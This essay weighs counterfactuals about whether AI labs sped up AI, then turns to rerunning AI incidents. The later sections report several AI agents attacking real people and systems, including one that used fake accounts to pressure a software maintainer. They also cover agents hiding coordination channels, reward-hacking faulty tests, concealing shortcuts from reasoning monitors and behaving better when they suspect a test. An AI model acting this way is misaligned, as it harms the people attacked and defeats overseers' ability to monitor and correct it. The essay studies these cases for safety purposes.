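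In this scenario, companies notice later that larger models work better, and by then computing is cheap. By 2026 a model the size of GPT-4 costs several million dollars to train, instead of $100 million or more. A year later companies have far more powerful systems and immediately use them internally. Errors look like routine software faults, so staff fix them one at a time and nobody asks whether the systems are pursuing goals of their own. By 2028 AI controls much of the economy and is almost as advanced as in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress.

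Manheim stresses that the scenario is a story and not evidence. He wrote it to challenge the assumption that a world without safety-minded founders would have had more time to make AI safe.

One reader replied that the world would have been much more similar to ours. The reader argued that the idea of thinking machines was already familiar from philosophy classes, films and the chess computer Deep Blue, and that plenty of ambitious engineers wanted to build them. The reader guessed that progress would be six months to a year behind, with different companies in the lead and less attention to the risks. Manheim answered that the reader was treating technology as predetermined. He pointed out that societies have neglected workable technologies for decades, and that Microsoft or Facebook might not have concentrated on language models.

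The evidence about Google suggests that Manheim is right about the slow start, because familiar ideas did not persuade its leaders to spend the money. The fast finish is harder to defend. In his scenario, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines licenses its technology to others during the pandemic, and chips become plentiful. Removing Yudkowsky or OpenAI does not make this likely, so it is a second change to history, which the minimal-rewrite rule discourages. The AI boom is also one reason chipmakers invested so much, so without it there would probably have been fewer and slower AI chips.

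In Manheim's scenario, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were never worried about AI either. But Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, so somebody else would probably have warned about this, though perhaps with less money and fewer researchers.

Even so, Manheim identifies a real trade-off. Suppose that large language models appear in 2020 and dangerous AI in 2030 in our world, but in 2025 and 2032 in the quiet world. Dangerous AI arrives two years later in the quiet world, but researchers have seven years to study its predecessors instead of ten. People who think safety research needs real models to work on may prefer our world, while those who think the important work is theoretical will prefer the extra two years. Christiano takes the first view. He thinks there was a real danger of a sudden jump once people applied cheap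 computing to neglected methods, and that this danger probably mattered more than the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed.

### What should we compare Anthropic with?

Anthropic is a narrower case with the same difficulty. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes the founders' belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models. Whether founding the company was a good idea depends on what its founders and everyone else would have done instead.

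If Anthropic's founders had left AI and nobody had replaced them, there would be one fewer company at the frontier. Amazon might have found no comparable place to invest the billions it put into Anthropic, since the founders had led much of the work on GPT-3 and few other people had that experience. Anthropic appears to have sped up AI more in this comparison than in the others.

Investors might instead have backed a different company that cared less about safety. Inflection and xAI both raised large sums, and a rich company can hire talent from its rivals. Anthropic's leaders tend to reason this way. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson quotes the company's warning that slowing down could backfire if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". She calls this reasoning circular. It could justify almost any speed, because there is always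 someone less cautious.

If Anthropic's founders had stayed, OpenAI would have kept its GPT-3 team and might have moved faster, but it would also have had one fewer competitor. Its most cautious leaders might have restrained it, or they might have been overruled. Hao reports that the founders' relations with Altman had already broken down, so anyone proposing this counterfactual also has to explain why they would have stayed.

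The table gives invented scores for the three comparisons. It measures safety benefits by the number of months of delay that would be equally valuable.

| Compared with | Months by which Anthropic speeds up AI | Value of its safety benefits, in months | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No company** | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| **A different company** | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| **The same people at OpenAI** | 3 | 2 | −1 |

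Anthropic does the same things in every row. A critic who chooses the first row and a defender who chooses the second could therefore agree about everything Anthropic did. Neither should choose just one row, because in 2021 nobody knew which alternative would follow. If the three alternatives had chances of 20%, 50% and 30%, the expected net effect would be +1.1 months. Swapping the first two chances would change it to −1.0 months.

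People are still arguing about this in 2026. In one online debate, a commenter who was unsure whether Anthropic had been good overall complained that critics compare it with nothing, when the realistic alternative was a frontier led by OpenAI and Google. Another thought that founding OpenAI had been a mistake but founding Anthropic had not. A third replied that a race between two companies is easier to stop than a race between three. A two-company race also gives each company more reason to invest in safety, since a company with a one-in-two chance of winning has more to lose from a disaster than one with a one-in-three chance.

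The supposed benefits, like the harms, have to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Amodei has long hoped that Anthropic would start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies similar to Anthropic's after Anthropic published its own. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could have led all three companies to adopt similar policies, so the order of publication doesn't show that the other two copied Anthropic.

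Anthropic may also have made building AI seem more acceptable. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira argues that if a company so worried about AI builds it anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This effect could be large, and it wouldn't appear in any estimate of investment or computing power. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that Anthropic is well placed to work on the problem, though he too would prefer that nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

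An exchange in the autumn of 2026 shows how easily people skip the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed things Anthropic had done to speed up AI, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting the California safety law SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. Both lists describe what Anthropic did, but to work out the effects, we would need to know whether SB 53 would have passed without Anthropic's support and who would otherwise have used the computing power.

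### Choices that depend on the answer

A researcher who finds a way to make AI easier to control today faces much the same choice as Christiano did in 2017, because the method may also make AI more useful and so more profitable. The history of RLHF is a good reason to take that possibility seriously, but the decision depends mainly on present facts. If five other teams are about to publish the same idea, keeping it secret achieves little. If nobody else is close, the researcher could share it with safety teams first, or publish the findings about risk without explaining how to reproduce the method.

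Deciding whether to join a frontier company requires a different counterfactual from judging whether it should have been founded. If an engineer turns down a job, the company will probably hire someone nearly as good. If the replacement would do 95% as much, joining speeds up the company by only 5% of one engineer's work. A safety researcher's impact is also reduced, because a replacement would have done some of the same good. The reduction should be smaller if few people have the right skills, or if the researcher would oppose a reckless release and the replacement would not. An engineer's view of whether Anthropic should have been founded therefore doesn't settle whether to work there.

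The past matters more for someone thinking of founding a company. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as more trustworthy alternatives to an existing leader, and each became another strong competitor. These are only two cases, and they are closely related, but a founder who wants to try again should be able to explain what would be different. A new company would also enter a far more crowded field than Anthropic did in 2021, so it would be less likely to start a race or lead one.

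Many other decisions don't depend on who sped up AI. RLHF is now common knowledge, so abandoning it would not recover the lost time. Closing Anthropic today would not recreate a world in which it never existed, because its employees, customers and computing power could go to its rivals. A government considering safety rules needs to know what AI companies are doing now, not whether they would exist without Yudkowsky.

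A donor may still want to know how far to trust people who said they would make AI safer by building it. The donor can check part of this without imagining another history. For example, Calvin lists a change to Anthropic's safety policy that, he says, dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. The donor can compare the old policy with the new one.

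## Which parts of AI's own past can be run again?

Developers can rerun some of what their own AI systems have done, though nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI. A language model's output depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the text it receives and some random numbers, and a developer can save all of these. Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task step by step, deletes a customer's files at step 40. With the weights, the log and a copy of the computer the agent was using, an engineer can go back to step 39, change one instruction and let the agent continue, as many times as she likes.

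Developers also save copies of a model during training, much as Lenski's laboratory freezes bacteria, so they can restart training from an earlier stage. But restarting training doesn't rerun the decisions of a company's rivals, investors or regulators, so none of this helps settle whether Anthropic sped up AI.

### New random numbers or the same ones

Suppose a coding agent finds that one of the tests for its code is faulty. It has a 30% chance of reporting the fault, a 30% chance of cheating to pass, and a 40% chance of submitting honest code that fails. In this run, it cheats. Would it have cheated if its instructions had included a reminder to report faulty tests?

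An engineer can add the reminder and run the agent again with new random numbers. Suppose she does this 1,000 times, and the agent now reports the fault in 60% of runs, cheats in 30% and submits honest code in 10%. The reminder makes no difference to the average rate of cheating. This answers one of Pearl's "doing" questions, but not the question about the original run, in which the agent cheated. To answer that, she has to add the reminder and keep the original run's random numbers.

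Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, show how to do this for text, which a model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They assume that the software adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each possible token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked exactly as often as its probability requires. Here is one set of random numbers that would have led the agent to cheat.

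| | Report the fault | Cheat | Submit honest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of probability, no reminder | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Random number | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| **Total, no reminder** | −1.1 | **0.0** | −1.2 |
| Log of probability, with reminder | −0.5 | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| **Total, same random numbers** | −0.4 | **0.0** | −2.6 |

With these numbers, the agent would have cheated even with the reminder. If the random number for reporting had been 0.9, it would still have cheated without the reminder but would have reported the fault with it.

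If nobody recorded the random numbers, researchers can infer which ones are likely, given that the agent cheated. Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this to find out how a given sentence would have read if someone had altered the model before it wrote the sentence. For the coding agent, the chance that cheating wins both times is

1 / (1 + 2 + 4/3) = 3/13,

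where 2 and 4/3 are the best odds that reporting and honest code each reach against cheating, with or without the reminder. Dividing by the 30% chance of cheating in the first place gives 10/13. So there is a 77% chance that this agent would have cheated despite the reminder, compared with 30% for a fresh run.

The 77% depends on the assumption about how the software uses random numbers to pick an option. It could instead lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in the order report, cheat, honest code, and draw a single number. Without the reminder, cheating covers the stretch from 0.3 to 0.6. With the reminder, reporting covers everything up to 0.6, so any number that led to cheating now leads to a report, and the chance that the agent would still have cheated is zero. If the list had started with cheating, the chance would be 100%. All these methods produce each choice at the same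 rate in fresh runs, so no experiment on the agent's choices can tell them apart, just as none could distinguish the two models of the machine with the hidden coin.

Chatzi and colleagues defend their choice with counterfactual stability, the principle that the winning option can lose only to one whose odds against it have improved. If a model picked A when A had a 60% chance and B had 40%, it would still pick A if A's chance rose to 70%. The principle is reasonable, but it remains an assumption unless the engineer knows that her software works this way. If she knows that it uses the line, the true answer depends on the order of a list. That order shouldn't affect whether she adds the reminder to future instructions, because she needs only the results of fresh runs to decide.

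*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel method always makes the token the model actually chose more likely in the counterfactual. This makes sense only if the token means the same thing in both cases. If "A" meant cheating in the old instructions and reporting in the new ones, the method would still favour "A", which now means the opposite action.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) extends the idea to students' writing. Nobody can look up a student's random numbers, so the method uses a language model as a stand-in for the student and recovers numbers that would have led the model to write the same text. Someone could do this with one of Chamberlain's speeches, but the recovered numbers would be the model's, not Chamberlain's.

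### Going back over real incidents

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a cybersecurity test. Agents in the test had targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026).

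AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and its *Incident Report* found unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs. So the incident was not isolated, although the 8% rate is an average across the models and may not be close to any one model's rate.

AISI's researchers then rebuilt the test with simulated targets and ran it again. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that, as in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were simulated, although in the rebuilt test they were. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so a sincere mistake about who was real can't easily explain all of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies'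 models.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed its old transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

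A transcript can show that Claude was told it was in a simulation, but not whether it would have stopped if it had known the truth. To find out, Anthropic could restart each run just before the attack, correct the false statement and connect Claude to a copy of the website. Reading the logs still has to come first, because nobody can rerun an incident they haven't noticed. The number of runs that went well also matters. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs, which would be a habit if there were five runs in total but a rare failure if there were a million.

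### Teams of agents that can see each other cheat

A researcher can start thousands of copies of an AI agent from the same state, which is impossible with groups of people because they can't forget what they have seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments this way, with 20,111 agents in total. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were instructed not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

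Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. This comparison couldn't show whether being in a team caused the difference, because the team instructions also contained a sentence explaining that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Vaid showed that the sentence was the cause by testing it separately. When he gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

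Vaid also planted the same cheat in the record and changed only its label. Agents copied it 96% of the time when it was labelled as accepted by the system, but 68% of the time when Vaid added a line about an audit reversing the acceptance. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Vaid considers the experiments better evidence than the agents' explanations, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour. Historians face the same problem with memoirs, but they can't run such experiments.

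These were all fresh runs, so they give average effects. But some of the effects are so large that they nearly settle the single cases too. Among agents running on OpenAI's gpt-4.1, 9% cheated with no accepted cheat in the record and 86% with one. Tian and Pearl's formula for the probability of necessity gives a lower limit here of

(0.86 − 0.09) / 0.86 = 90%.

Setting aside sampling error, at least 90% of the gpt-4.1 agents that cheated after seeing one accepted cheat would not have cheated without seeing it. The gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated 44% of the time without seeing an accepted cheat and 96% of the time after seeing one, so the formula puts the same share between 54% and 58% for them. Neither result needs any assumption about random numbers.

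The evidence about large groups is thinner. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents stayed silent and 12% in networks where they posted warnings. Each figure covers 764 agents, but they came from only four networks, and agents in the same network influence each other. The comparison is therefore closer to having four reruns of each condition than hundreds. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheater.

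We can learn more from even four reruns than from one. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes a Google DeepMind study of a single group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker, and the trick spread through a shared library while other agents raised the alarm and suggested fixes. From one group, we can't tell whether another agent would soon have found the same trick if the first had not, or whether agents would usually raise the alarm.

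Results may not carry over to other models either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### Restarting a model's education

To answer questions about why a model behaves as it does, researchers have to rerun part of its training. Google's Gemini models first learn to predict text (pretraining), then go through supervised fine-tuning on good answers, followed by further stages such as reinforcement learning. A team at Google DeepMind applied the fine-tuning to a model that had only been pretrained. To their surprise, most of the safety-related properties they were interested in seemed to come from those two stages. They caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions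 of Gemini. The later stages might also have produced some of the same properties if the fine-tuning had not.

Google got another comparison by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company that looked only at the reasoning could have thought the model had become more honest.

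We can't tell how much of this rise the penalty caused without knowing where the 11.2% comes from. If it describes the same model before the penalty began, other changes during training, such as harder tasks or the model's growing ability, could explain part of the rise. The best comparison would be a second run from the same saved copy, differing only in the penalty. Even then, two runs can differ by chance, so several runs with the penalty and several without would be better.

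Deliberate experiments make Google's interpretation more believable. Vaid describes 2025 work in which Baker and colleagues added a monitor of models' reasoning to their training reward. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Google says in its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

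OpenAI's explanation for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is untested because nobody has rerun the training. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared file store as a noticeboard, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mynavi News' *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか* (2026). When OpenAI rebuilt the file store and erased the noticeboard, the agents set up another channel, so they evidently didn't need the first one. OpenAI suggested that the agents had learned to cooperate in training tasks that allowed it, then kept doing so elsewhere. METR, an outside evaluator, analysed about 1,300 transcripts but did not test that explanation. A test would compare these agents with ones trained without the cooperative tasks.

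Anthropic tested a different explanation, that badly designed training tasks teach models to hack. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called "Hacker Opus", on the worst tasks they could find. When they placed it in a replica of the conditions before the Hugging Face attack, it hacked. It was no worse than ordinary Opus on tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded. This is good evidence that bad tasks can cause such behaviour, but not that they caused it in OpenAI's agents, which had different training.

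Repeating a full training run is often too expensive. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, quoted in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, estimates that training a model like Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google abandoned, could cost up to $400 million. Eight training runs, matching the eight versions of the music market that Salganik and colleagues ran, could cost up to $3.2 billion. Researchers can instead rerun just the last stage or train a smaller model, but then they have to assume that rerunning the earlier stages, or using the full-size model, would not change the result.

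### What a rerun can't restore

Reruns need access that few people have. OpenAI supplied the data for METR's investigation, which lasted six days. AI agents did much of the analysis, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. Companies also withdraw old models, so an outsider checking a result may have to use a newer model and hope it behaves the same way. Models with public weights are easier to study. Vaid could examine the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed an example of cheating that had been accepted, and found signs that the model treated the acceptance as permission.

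The outside world is harder to restore than the model. AISI can return Mythos 5 to the moment before it contacted the software maintainer, but the maintainer will remember the fake accounts. Researchers shouldn't let a model attack real people again just to see how often it does so. They can use a simulated maintainer instead, though it may be easier to fool or may respond too quickly. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so its reruns will need copies of websites as well.

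A model that is run again in a copy of a past situation may suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it thinks a situation is real and 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of reruns, it will misbehave in about 2.7% of them. Suppose also that a clearer instruction halves the rate when the model thinks the situation is real but has no effect when it suspects a test. The rate in the reruns will fall only from 2.7% to 2.3%, and a developer might discard an instruction that would have prevented half of the real incidents.

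A new model can also look safer than it is if it suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Reading the models' reasoning may not settle the question. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

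Rerunning an incident with nothing changed is a useful check. If a model misbehaved in 8% of the original runs but only 1% of the reruns, something about the copy has altered its behaviour, and the effect of any further change will be hard to interpret. Starting from a real log also helps, because the model receives exactly the same text as the first time, with no new sign that it is in a copy until the copy responds differently from the real world. An engineer investigating the deleted files should therefore restart the agent at step 39 instead of inventing a similar task.
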